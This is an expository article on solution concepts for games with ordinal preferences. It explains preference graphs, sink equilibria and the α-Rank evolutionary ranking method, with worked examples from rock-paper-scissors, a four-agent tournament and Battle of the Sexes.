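# α-Rank and other ranking-based solution concepts for games with ordinal preferences

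## Preferences, utilities and the graph of improving moves

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. A *solution concept* is a rule for predicting the outcomes of such a situation from its description. The standard one, the Nash equilibrium, in its general form requires numbers for how much each participant values each outcome, on a scale where averages are meaningful. These numbers are often unavailable. A parent, for example, can usually say which of two schools is better but would struggle to say by how much. Several solution concepts therefore work wholly or mostly from the order of people's preferences. One of them is α-Rank, which ranks strategies by how long an evolutionary process of improving moves stays at each one.

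### Games and equilibria

A *normal-form game* consists of a list of players and, for each player, a finite list of strategies and a utility function. A *strategy profile* specifies one strategy for each player, and each player's utility function assigns a number (the payoff) to every profile. Players may also randomize, for example by choosing heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. A profile is *mixed* if some player randomizes and *pure* otherwise. A player's utility for a mixed profile is the average of their payoffs over the pure profiles that might result, weighted by probability.

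A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Complete Characterization of Nash Solutions in Ordinal Games* (Peterson, 2005) describes a version in which two prisoners in separate cells each decide whether to inform on the other. Each serves five years if both inform and two years if neither does. If only one informs, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves ten. Informing shortens a prisoner's sentence from two years to one if the other stays silent, and from ten to five if the other informs. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to inform, although both would prefer mutual silence.

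The argument would still hold if the ten-year prison sentence were thirty years. A pure profile is an equilibrium if each player's strategy is at least as good as any alternative against the other players' strategies, which depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. Peterson's second example is the Cold War arms race. Nobody could have written down a credible utility function for the United States or the Soviet Union, but the outcomes are easy to rank. From best to worst, each side's ranking is arming alone, both disarming, both arming, and disarming alone. The prisoners have the same ranking, so the only equilibrium is again the bad one, in which both sides arm.

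### Why randomizing brings the numbers back

An *ordinal preference* ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. *Cardinal utility* assigns outcomes numbers whose averages rank lotteries. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. This ranking does not determine whether they prefer B for certain or a coin flip between A and C. If the utilities of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the coin flip has an average utility of 5, so B is better. If they are 10, 1 and 0, the coin flip is better.

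John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among lotteries satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if assigning a number to each outcome and maximizing the average. The numbers are unique up to scale and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. Measuring them requires finding, for each outcome B ranked between the best outcome A and the worst outcome C, the lottery between A and C that the person considers exactly as good as B. This is difficult for a parent choosing a school, or for a government.

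Matching pennies is the simplest game in which the numerical payoffs matter. Two players each lay down a penny. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ, with the winner getting 1 and the loser −1. No pure profile is an equilibrium, because the loser would always gain by turning their coin over. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between heads and tails, since a player who strictly preferred one would always play it. If the column player plays heads with probability q, the row player expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, which are equal at q = 1/2.

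If the row player's payoff for heads-heads rises from 1 to 3, heads is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 and tails is still worth 1 − 2q, so the two are equal at q = 1/3. The row player still prefers heads against heads and tails against tails, and the column player's payoffs have not changed, but in equilibrium the column player now plays heads a third of the time.

The change altered the row player's ranking slightly, by breaking a tie between the two ways of matching. But the equilibrium can change even when the ranking does not. Payoffs of 2 and 3 give the same ranking of all four outcomes, yet the column player's equilibrium probability of heads is 2/5 at a payoff of 2 and 1/3 at a payoff of 3. In general, a payoff of h gives a probability q = 2/(h + 3), and as h ranges over all values above −1, q takes every value between 0 and 1. An analyst who knows only which side the row player prefers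 against each of the column player's choices can conclude that the column player randomizes, but cannot determine the probabilities.

### Three kinds of ordinal knowledge

"We only know the preferences" can mean several things, and some of them are much less useful than others.

In Cruz and Simaan's *Ordinal games and generalized Nash and Stackelberg solutions* (2000), each player ranks all the outcomes of the game. Cruz and Simaan wanted a game theory for social and political science, and for large engineering problems, where a payoff function is hard or impossible to define. They called the usual games cardinal and their own ordinal, and carried over both the Nash equilibrium and the Stackelberg solution, in which one player moves first. In an ordinal version of rock-paper-scissors, each player ranks the three wins equal first, the three draws equal below them and the three losses equal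 last.

Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nash without Numbers* that an equilibrium concept does not need each player's full ranking of the profiles. To check whether a player wants to leave a profile, one holds the other players' actions fixed and compares that player's own options, so how the player would like the others to behave is irrelevant. The paper defines a *context-ordinal game* as one that contains only each player's rankings of their own actions, given what the others do.

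Peterson's thesis counts the ordinal games with two players and two strategies each. A player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. Only 16 remain if the only comparisons that count are between outcomes that differ in a player's own action alone. Twelve of these have exactly one pure equilibrium, two have two, and two have none. Peterson infers that an unknown two-by-two game has a 75% chance of having exactly one pure equilibrium. That follows only if every ranking is equally likely, and there is little reason to think this is true of the games people actually face.

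The smaller ranking isn't enough to judge whether an equilibrium is good for the players, which takes the fuller ranking. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) shows how to give any chosen profile the highest total payoff without changing any own-action comparison. Suppose two prisoners get 1 each if both inform and 2 each if both stay silent, and if only one informs, the informer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Adding 5 to each prisoner's payoff whenever the other informs still leaves informing better for each of them in every case (6 against 5, and 3 against 2). But mutual informing now gives both 6, the best outcome in the game, so the dilemma is gone even though the own-action rankings are the same.

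When players rank prizes but their strategies lead to lotteries over those prizes, the ranking may not be enough to compare even pure profiles. *α-Rank-Collections* (Pieroth and Bichler, 2022) illustrates this with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two players compete for one resource. A Hawk facing a Dove gets the resource, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves each have a 50% chance of the resource and otherwise get nothing. Two Hawks fight, and each has a 50% chance of the resource and a 50% chance of incurring the cost of losing. Both players prefer the resource to nothing, and nothing to the cost.

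Hawk is always the better reply to Dove, since getting the resource for certain is better than a half chance of it. The better reply to Hawk depends on the players' utilities, even when both players rank the resource above nothing and nothing above the cost. If the utilities are 4 for the resource, 0 for nothing and −2 for the cost, fighting gives an average utility of 1, which is better than retreating, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they are 2, 0 and −4, fighting gives an average of −1, and the game has two pure equilibria, each with one Hawk and one Dove. If the first player has the first set of utilities and the second player has the second set, the only equilibrium is for the first to fight and the second to retreat.

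One could also ask the players to rank the lotteries. In Hawk-Dove, one extra question to each player would be enough. Pieroth and Bichler reply that even a few prizes allow a great many lotteries, and that each additional ranking makes the measurement harder. This is a problem in school choice, where a place may depend on a random draw.

### The preference graph

Rankings of one's own actions are exactly enough to draw a picture of the game. The *preference graph* has a node for every pure profile. Whenever two profiles differ in one player's strategy only, an arrow runs to the profile which that player prefers; if the player is indifferent, arrows run both ways. Other authors call it the response graph or better-response graph. Here it is for three games, with the row player's choice written first:

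```
Prisoner's Dilemma     Coordination           Matching pennies

(S,S) --> (S,I)        (L,L) <-- (L,R)        (H,H) --> (H,T)
  |         |            ^         |            ^         |
  v         v            |         v            |         v
(I,S) --> (I,I)        (R,L) --> (R,R)        (T,H) <-- (T,T)

S silent, I inform     L left, R right        H heads, T tails
```

Vertical arrows are moves by the row player and horizontal arrows are moves by the column player. In the coordination game, two drivers want to choose the same side of the road. Up to renaming players and strategies, two-by-two games without ties have only one other graph, in which only one player has a strategy that is best whatever the other player does, as in the mixed Hawk-Dove pairing above.

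Two profiles belong to the same *strongly connected component* if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. A *sink component* is a strongly connected component that no arrow leaves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only sink component is mutual informing. The coordination game has two, (L,L) and (R,R). In matching pennies the four profiles form a loop, so the only sink component contains all of them. When there are no ties, the sink components with a single member are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

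Every finite game has at least one sink component, though some have no pure equilibrium. To find one, we can start at any profile and follow the arrows, leaving the current component whenever an arrow leads out of it. We can never return to a component we have left, and there are finitely many profiles, so we eventually reach a sink component, which no arrow leaves.

The idea comes from computer science. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, introduced the *sink equilibrium*, another name for the sink component, because they found it unrealistic to expect randomization in many practical games, such as auctions. In one of their examples, each player has one responsible strategy and many irresponsible ones. For any fixed choices by the others, some irresponsible strategy pays best, but which one depends on exactly what the others choose. When the others randomize,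 a player has little chance of guessing the right one, so in a Nash equilibrium most players behave responsibly and the total payoff is close to the best possible. Players who see each other's current choices and respond in turn end up in a sink equilibrium where everyone is irresponsible, and with n players the total payoff is worse than the best possible by a factor of n.

The best-response graph of Goemans and colleagues has an arrow only for a player's best available move, whereas the preference graph has one for every improving move. The two graphs are the same in two-by-two games but can differ in larger ones, where neither is always better. For example, matching pennies can be extended with a third option for the column player, "tails, and pay a fee of half a point". This option is always worse than plain tails, so no sensible player should use it. But it is better than losing with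 heads, so an improving move leads to it, and the sink component of the preference graph includes it, while that of the best-response graph does not. Biggar and Shames draw a preference graph with the same flaw, and they note that common learning rules, such as the replicator dynamics (equations in which a strategy's share grows with its payoff advantage), eliminate strategies like this one in the long run. But they also give a two-by-three game in which the best-response graph's sink leaves out a strategy that the unique Nash equilibrium uses. They prefer the graph of all improving moves because they think it fits the known behaviour of learning processes better.

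### From arrows to frequencies

In matching pennies, the sink component contains all four profiles, so it rules none of them out. Determining which profiles come up most often requires a *Markov chain*, a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

*STAT 380 Markov Chains* (Lockhart, 2021) gives an example with weather. After a dry day, the next day is dry with probability 3/5 and wet with probability 2/5. After a wet day, it is dry with probability 1/5 and wet with probability 4/5. Starting from a dry day, the chance of a dry day is 0.6 after one step, 0.44 after two and 0.376 after three, and it approaches 1/3. The long-run shares of dry and wet days, D and W, form a *stationary distribution*, meaning that one more step leaves them unchanged. Therefore D = (3/5)D + (1/5)W, which gives W = 2D. Since the shares add up to one, D =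 1/3 and W = 2/3.

A Markov chain can be defined on a preference graph in the same way, with profiles as states. At each step, one of the two players is picked at random and switches if switching is an improvement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the chain reaches mutual informing and stays there. In the coordination game, it ends at (L,L) or (R,R), depending on where it starts and, if it starts at a mismatch, on who moves first. Any mixture of these two profiles is a stationary distribution, so the chain alone does not determine how much weight each gets. Within a single sink component, the stationary distribution is unique. In matching pennies, each profile has one way out, which the chain takes with probability 1/2, so it spends a quarter of the time at each of the four profiles. Raising the heads-heads payoff to 3 does not change this, but at the Nash equilibrium HH, HT, TT and TH then have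 probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

The shares of 1/4 don't follow from ordinal preferences alone, because they depend on the assumption that every improving move is equally likely. Biggar and Shames acknowledge that the graph determines which profiles have a positive share, but that the size of the shares depends on the probabilities attached to the arrows, and no choice of these is obviously right. For example, the chance of a move could be proportional to the player's gain. In the game with the payoff of 3, the row player gains 4 by moving from (T,H) to (H,H), and every other move gains 2. The chain then leaves (T,H) twice as fast as the other profiles, so the share of (T,H) is 1/7 and each of the others has 2/7. Doubling all of the column player's payoffs leaves her preferences unchanged, even over lotteries, but it changes the shares to 2/5 for (H,T) and 1/5 for each of the others.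 This happens because the rule compares one player's gains with another's, and the scale of each player's utility is arbitrary.

A method that turns the graph into a numerical ranking needs a rule for the speed of each move, and that rule can make the ranking depend on utilities again. α-Rank takes its rule from a model of how a rare mutant strategy spreads through a population.

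## Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes: how α-Rank computes a ranking

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced α-Rank in 2019, in *α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution*, as a way to rank strategies, particularly computer agents, in games with any number of players. The method models a finite population for each player in the game, with each individual using one strategy. Individuals tend to copy others who do better, and very rarely one switches to a new strategy at random. The score of a strategy profile is the share of time the populations spend at it in the long run.

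Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes is a good game for working through the calculation. Paper beats rock for a win of 0.5, scissors beats paper for only 0.1, and rock beats scissors for 1. The loser loses what the winner gains, and a draw is worth nothing. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |

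To find the Nash equilibrium for comparison, *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) uses the fact that neither player can come out ahead on average in an equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game. No strategy can then earn more than zero against the equilibrium mix, and any strategy in the mix must earn exactly zero. If the mix plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, zero earnings require s = 0.5p for rock, 0.5r = 0.1s for paper, and 0.1p = r for scissors. So p = 10r and s = 5r, and the equilibrium is (1/16, 5/8, 5/16).

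Each strategy's probability is proportional to the stake in the match between the other two. Paper is common because rock's win over scissors is so large that rock would be very attractive without a lot of paper to beat it.

### One population changes at a time

α-Rank assumes that mutations are extremely rare, so it only has to track states in which everyone in a population plays the same strategy. Suppose everyone in a population plays rock and one individual switches to paper. Copying then continues until paper has died out or everyone plays it. If the next mutation almost never arrives before that happens, the population is nearly always uniform, and its history is a series of jumps from one uniform state to another. If mutations were frequent, the populations would usually contain a mixture of strategies, and there are far too many mixtures to track. Two populations of 20 individuals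 with four strategies each have about three million possible states.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved this for a broad class of copying processes in which players can copy only strategies already in use. As the mutation rate shrinks, the share of time with two strategies present shrinks in proportion to it, and the share with three or more shrinks faster still. In the limit, the long-run shares of K strategies are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain with only K states. The chance of a jump from "all play i" to "all play j" is the chance that one j-mutant appears times the chance that it takes over.

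*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) extends the theorem to games with a separate population for each role. Mutations are so rare that while a mutant strategy is spreading or dying out in one population, the others are likely to stay uniform. An individual's payoff depends only on what the other populations play, so the payoff gap between mutants and residents stays the same until one group is gone. This makes the chance of a takeover easy to calculate. In the example with two populations of 20, the theorem reduces the three million states to 16.

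Veller and Hayward also estimate how rare mutations have to be. A mutant takes over or dies out within on the order of N generations, where N is the population size. With two populations, keeping the chance of a second mutant in that time below 5% requires a mutation rate per individual below about 0.05/(2N²), or one in 16,000 for populations of 20. Mutations at a single site in human DNA, at about one in 100 million per generation, are rare enough for populations of up to about 1,500. The condition is harder to interpret for learning, because a "generation" is just the time between strategy revisions and may be very short.

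Matching pennies may need much rarer mutations, because under strong selection two populations can keep each other mixed for a very long time. For two populations of 20, the bound on the mutation rate that Veller and Hayward would expect in such cases is around one in four billion. This is a limitation for α-Rank, whose best-known results assume very strong selection. The method takes the mutation rate to zero before making selection stronger, and reversing the order could give a different answer.

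### The chance that a mutant takes over

At each step, the model picks two individuals at random from a population. The first copies the second's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where d is the second's payoff minus the first's. In this logistic rule, the parameter α, called the ranking intensity, sets how much payoffs matter. At α = 0, the first copies with probability 50% whatever the payoffs are. If the second's payoff is 0.5 higher, the first copies with probability 62% at α = 1 and 99% at α = 10.

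Let m be the population size and Δ the mutants' payoff minus the residents' payoff. The number of mutants changes only when the model picks one mutant and one resident. If it picks the resident first, the resident copies the mutant with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)), raising the number by one. If it picks the mutant first, the mutant copies the resident with probability 1/(1 + e^(αΔ)), lowering the number by one. Both orders are equally likely, so a fall is g = e^(−αΔ) times as likely as a rise, however many mutants there are.

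Now let h(k) be the chance that the mutants take over when there are k of them, so that h(0) = 0 and h(m) = 1. The next change leads to k + 1 or k − 1 mutants, with odds of 1 to g. Therefore h(k) is the average of h(k + 1) and h(k − 1) with those weights, which rearranges to

h(k + 1) − h(k) = g × [h(k) − h(k − 1)].

Each additional mutant adds g times as much to the chance of success as the previous one did. The first adds h(1), which is the fixation probability ρ, the second adds ρg, the third ρg², and so on. The m steps from no mutants to m mutants must add up to 1, so ρ(1 + g + g² + … + g^(m−1)) = 1. Summing the series gives α-Rank's central formula:

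ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

When the mutant and the residents do equally well, g is 1, the sum has m equal terms, and ρ = 1/m. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) calls this the neutral fixation probability, the probability that one individual's strategy spreads to the whole population by chance alone.

In a population of 50 with α = 1, a neutral mutant takes over 2% of the time. A mutant with an advantage of 0.5 takes over 39% of the time. It usually disappears despite its advantage because a single individual can easily switch back before anyone copies it. A mutant with a disadvantage of 0.5 takes over about once in 100 billion attempts.

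The formula doesn't depend much on the logistic rule. Veller and Hayward use the Moran process, a standard population genetics model in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness. If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, this process has exactly the same fixation probability. A well-known approximation for the Wright-Fisher process, in which the whole population reproduces at once, has the same form.

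### From takeovers to scores

α-Rank puts these probabilities into a transition matrix over the pure strategy profiles. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, state it compactly. From a given profile, list every profile that differs in one player's strategy only, and let η be one divided by the number of these. The chance of moving to a particular one of them is ηρ, where ρ uses the payoff change for the player who switches. The chance of moving to any profile that differs in two or more players' strategies is zero. With the remaining probability, the populations stay as they are.

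Two-player rock-paper-scissors has nine profiles with four possible changes each, so η = 1/4. Symmetric games have a shorter version, in which a single population plays against itself. It has three states (all rock, all paper and all scissors) with two possible changes each, so η = 1/2.

When individuals play within one population, a mutant's payoff depends on how many other mutants there are. In a symmetric zero-sum game, however, the gap between mutant and resident payoffs is the same for any number of mutants. Suppose k of the m individuals are mutants, and their strategy wins w against the residents'. A mutant meets m − k residents among the m − 1 others, so its average payoff is w(m − k)/(m − 1). A resident meets k mutants, so its average payoff is −wk/(m − 1). The gap is wm/(m − 1), or about 1.02w when m = 50.

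The transition matrix for m = 50 and α = 0.5, with rows for the current state and columns for the next one, is:

| | to rock | to paper | to scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| from rock | 0.887 | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| from paper | 0.000 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| from scissors | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.798 |

The two entries of 0.000 are positive but tiny. In the stationary distribution, the flow into each state equals the flow out, so 0.113 times the share of rock must equal 0.200 times the share of scissors. This equation, the corresponding one for paper, and the condition that the shares add up to one give 0.17 for rock, 0.73 for paper and 0.10 for scissors.

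### Sweeping over α

Nothing in the game determines α, so Omidshafiei and colleagues calculate the distribution for a range of values and look at where it settles. OpenSpiel's *alpha rank*, a guide to the method in an open-source library of games, recommends such a sweep whenever the range of the payoffs is unknown, since the ranking should use a sufficiently high α. For a population of 50, the sweep gives:

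| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At very low α, copying is close to random, so the three strategies have about equal shares. As α increases, paper's share rises to almost three quarters, and then all three shares return to one third.

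The bulge arises because the population takes longer to leave some states than others. From α = 0.5 upwards, it nearly always moves in one direction, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. At α = 0.5 it stays at rock for about 9 steps on average, at paper for 37 and at scissors for 5. Paper lasts longest because the only strategy that beats it, scissors, gains just 0.1, so most scissors mutants die out before they can spread. As α rises, even a gain of 0.1 becomes enough for a mutant to spread reliably. At α = 100 practically every winning mutant takes over, so the population spends the same time at each state.

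Paper also has the highest probability in the Nash equilibrium, but for an unrelated reason. Its equilibrium probability is high because rock's win over scissors is large, while the bulge occurs because scissors' win over paper is small. Scissors has five times the probability of rock in the equilibrium, but a smaller share than rock for most of the sweep.

The results at intermediate values of α depend on utilities. The formula contains only the product of α and the payoff gap, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling α. With payoffs twice as large, the 0.73 for paper at α = 0.5 would appear at α = 0.25. An analyst who knows only who beats whom can therefore use only the last row of the table.

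How large α must be depends on the smallest payoff gap that matters. In this game that gap is 0.1, and α = 10 is still too low. If one of the wins were worth 0.001, α = 100 would also be too low, and the sweep would have to continue into the thousands.

### Markov-Conley chains and infinite α

The last row of the table follows from the limit as α goes to infinity, where ρ goes to 1 if the mutant does better than the residents and to 0 if it does worse. If they do equally well, ρ stays at 1/m, because α has no effect on a gap of zero. The populations therefore move along the arrows of the preference graph. At each step, a randomly chosen single change happens if it makes the player better off, doesn't happen if it makes the player worse off, and happens with probability 1/m if the player is indifferent.

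Omidshafiei and colleagues call such a random walk within a sink component a *Markov-Conley chain*, after Andrey Markov and Charles Conley. Conley proved that any dynamical system splits into a part that recurs and a part that only passes through. In a Markov-Conley chain, every strictly improving move from a profile has the same probability, and every move between equally good options is less likely by a factor of m. By their Theorem 2.5.1, the evolutionary model's Markov chain coincides with the Markov-Conley chain in the limit of infinite α. A game with several sink components, such as Battle of the Sexes, has several Markov-Conley chains.

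Both versions of rock-paper-scissors have a single sink component that contains every state. In the single-population version, each strategy beats one other and loses to one other, so each state has one way in and one way out, and each gets a share of one third. In the two-population version, each of the nine profiles has two improving moves leading in and two leading out. Each profile therefore gets one ninth, so each player again uses each strategy one third of the time.

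At this limit α-Rank is nearly an ordinal method. It uses the direction of each comparison, and the population size m matters only if there are ties. But, as with random walks on the preference graph, somebody still has to choose how likely each move is. The model gives equal probabilities because every improving mutant succeeds and mutants of every kind appear equally often. That mutants appear equally often is an assumption about behaviour. If people who play paper experimented half as often as the others, paper would last twice as long, and the limiting shares of rock, paper and scissors would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

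Fudenberg and Imhof point out this sensitivity to mutation rates in general. In one of their examples, a population of ten has three strategies, each the best reply to itself. When all mutations are equally likely, the population spends 6% of its time at strategy 2. When players of strategy 2 make mistakes a hundred times less often than the others, that share rises to 87%. In a population of 50, selection outweighs the difference in mistake rates, and the share is below 1% either way. A larger population doesn't reduce this sensitivity in rock-paper-scissors at infinite α, because the length of each stay depends only on how often a mutant playing the winning strategy appears.

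Software cannot use an infinite α directly, because the limiting chain has more than one stationary distribution if there are several sink components. Rowland and colleagues describe two solutions. One uses a large but finite α, so every move has a positive probability. The other uses the infinite-α chain but adds a small perturbation ε to every arrow, so the populations occasionally move in the wrong direction.

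*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) applies the second method to four agents, two good and two bad. Each good agent always beats both bad ones, the bad ones are equally matched, and G2 beats G1 in 55% of their games. G2 is the only state that no arrow leaves, so as ε shrinks to zero the scores become 1 for G2 and 0 for everyone else. G1 is nearly as good as G2 but gets the same score as two agents it always beats, because a 55% win rate counts as much as a 100% win rate. If ε is small but not zero, G1 ranks above the bad agents again. For example, if winning mutants take over 99% of the time and losing ones 1%, G1 scores about 0.019 and the bad agents 0.005 each.

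### A tournament with four agents

Rock-paper-scissors is too symmetric to show how α-Rank separates strategies at infinite α. Consider four agents, A, B, C and D, with these results:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | wins | loses | loses |
| B | loses | – | wins | wins |
| C | wins | loses | – | wins |
| D | wins | loses | loses | – |

B and C have two wins each, and A and D have one each. The population moves from its current agent to any agent that beats it, and all such moves are equally likely. From A it can move to C or D, from B only to A, from C only to B, and from D to B or C. With three possible mutants, each of these moves has probability 1/3, and the factor of 1/3 cancels when flows in and out balance:

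- A: 2A = B, because there are two ways out and the only way in is from B.
- B: B = C + D.
- C: C = A + D.
- D: 2D = A.

Setting D to 1 gives A = 2, B = 4 and C = 3, and the four values add up to 10. The α-Rank scores are therefore 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D.

A profile's score is the product of how long each stay there lasts on average and how often the population arrives. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* interprets the score as a measure of how well a profile resists invasion by other strategies, but this accounts only for the length of the stays. B and C each lose to one agent, so they resist invasion equally well, but B scores higher. A and D each lose to two agents, but A scores twice as much as D. Stays last three steps on average at B and C, and one and a half at A and D. The population arrives at A twice as often as at D because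 every departure from B leads to A.

For the Nash equilibrium, let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) gives a quick test for games of this kind. If a win scores two points, a draw one and a loss none, a mix is an equilibrium strategy exactly when it averages at least one point against every option. Playing A, B and C with probability 1/3 each averages exactly one point against each of them, since the three form an ordinary rock-paper-scissors cycle. Against D it averages 4/3, because B and C beat D and only A loses to it, so this mix is an equilibrium strategy. D cannot be part of any equilibrium, because it would lose on average against this mix. Without D only the cycle remains, so the equilibrium is unique.

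| Agent | Wins | Nash equilibrium | α-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

D is also *weakly dominated* by C, which means C does at least as well as D against every opponent and better against some. Both beat A and lose to B. Against C, C draws and D loses. Against D, C wins and D draws. It may seem strange that a ranking method gives D a positive score, since nobody has any reason to choose it over C.

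### Advice and description

The Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is good advice on how to play. Here, playing A, B and C with probability 1/3 each at least breaks even on average against any opponent. Playing each strategy with a probability equal to its α-Rank score has no such guarantee. An opponent who always played B would lose to A, which has a score of 0.2, but beat C and D, which together have 0.4, and so would win 0.2 per game on average.

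With the unequal stakes, always playing rock earns an average of 1/6 per game against an opponent who plays each strategy a third of the time. But no strategy earns more than zero on average against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) found the same difference in another biased rock-paper-scissors game. α-Rank gave the three strategies equal weight, but their payoffs against that mix were unequal. A rating based on an equilibrium gave all three the same payoff.

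α-Rank's numbers describe what happens in a population whose members copy success and rarely experiment. If someone looked in on the tournament population at a random moment in the distant future, they would find everyone using B with probability 0.4. They would hardly ever find A, B and C in equal numbers, since the population is nearly always uniform.

Adding the equilibrium mix as a fourth strategy in rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes shows how far apart the two aims are. The mix breaks even on average against rock, paper, scissors and itself, so it is the safest strategy. Yet at infinite α it scores 1/4, the same as each of the other three. Because it ties with everything, it takes over a population with probability only 1/m per attempt, and each rival replaces it with the same probability. The population seldom reaches the mix but stays there for a long time, and these effects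 cancel exactly.

D's score in the tournament makes sense in the same way. C does better than D only against C or D, so in a population where everyone plays A, a D-mutant does exactly as well as a C-mutant, and D accounts for half of the takeovers. A player never gains by choosing D over C, and removing D from the tournament leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged, but it does change how the population evolves in the long run. Without D, the other three agents get one third each, so B ranks first only because D is present.

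## Battle of the Sexes: how α-Rank chooses between several stable outcomes

At infinite α, α-Rank uses only the direction of preferences when the preference graph has a single sink component, but many games have several. The standard example is Battle of the Sexes, in which two people choose between the opera (O) and the movies (M). Player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 the movies, but above all they want to be together. With player 1's payoff first, the game is:

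| | Player 2: O | Player 2: M |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: O | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: M | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

No arrow of the preference graph leaves (O,O) or (M,M), so at infinite α any mixture of the two is a stationary distribution, as in the coordination game with two drivers. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) argue in *α-Rank* that their method has an advantage over the Nash equilibrium because it produces one ranking for every game. They get a single ranking by keeping α finite, so the populations occasionally move against an arrow and cross from one sink component to the other. The time spent at each outcome then depends on how likely these harmful moves are.

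### The cheapest way out

Let ρ(Δ) be the fixation probability of a mutant whose payoff exceeds the residents' by Δ. For a mutant that does worse by the same amount, the formula gives

ρ(−Δ) = (1 − e^(αΔ)) / (1 − e^(mαΔ)) = (e^(αΔ) − 1) / (e^(mαΔ) − 1).

Taking e^(αΔ) out of the numerator and e^(mαΔ) out of the denominator leaves ρ(Δ) with a factor in front:

ρ(−Δ) = e^(−(m−1)αΔ) × ρ(Δ)

So the chance of a harmful takeover shrinks exponentially with the size of the loss. Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate the game with a population of 50 and α = 0.1. At (O,O), player 2 loses 2 by going to the movies alone, and player 1 loses 3. With these values, a mutant that loses 2 takes over about once in 100,000 attempts, and one that loses 3 about once in nine million. Almost every departure from (O,O) therefore begins in player 2's population.

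At (M,M) the losses are the other way round, so almost every departure begins in player 1's population. Both kinds of departure lead to (O,M), with player 1 at the opera and player 2 at the movies. From there, either player gains 2 by joining the other, so the populations are equally likely to end up at (O,O) or (M,M). They leave the two equilibria equally often, and so they spend half of the time at each. Omidshafiei and colleagues report the same result in their text and their table of scores. (One figure caption gives the second outcome as (M,O), which is a misprint.)

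In any two-by-two game with two strict equilibria (those where each player would lose by deviating alone), the result at large α depends on the smallest loss a player can take by deviating from each equilibrium. If this loss is a at equilibrium A and b at equilibrium B, the ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B scales like e^((m−1)α(a − b)). Unless a and b are equal, all the weight goes to the equilibrium with the larger loss as α goes to infinity.

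These shares describe a very long run. At α = 0.1, the populations stay at (O,O) for about 200,000 mutations on average before leaving, and at α = 1 for about 10⁴³, and mutations are assumed to be rare. An observer of real populations under strong selection would see them remain where they first settled, so the starting point would predict their behavior better than the stationary distribution would. Raising α sharpens the choice between the equilibria, but that choice also takes longer to emerge.

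### Ten times the utility for one player

Suppose we multiply player 1's utilities by ten. This changes none of player 1's preferences, even over lotteries. The payoffs become (30, 2) at (O,O) and (20, 3) at (M,M). The calculation below is not from Omidshafiei and colleagues, but it uses only their formula.

Leaving (O,O) now costs player 1 30 and player 2 still 2, so the cheapest exit costs 2. Leaving (M,M) costs player 1 20 and player 2 3, so the cheapest exit costs 3. The populations leave (O,O) far more often than (M,M), and the advantage of (M,M) grows like e^(49α). For a population of 50, the shares of time are:

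| α | (O,O), original | (M,M), original | (O,O), rescaled | (M,M), rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Larger payoffs for player 1 lead α-Rank to favour player 2's favourite outcome. When player 1's payoff gaps are 20 and 30, its population practically never makes a mistake, so player 2's population makes nearly all of them. Player 2's population makes fewer mistakes at the movies, its favourite outcome, because a mistake there lowers its payoff more.

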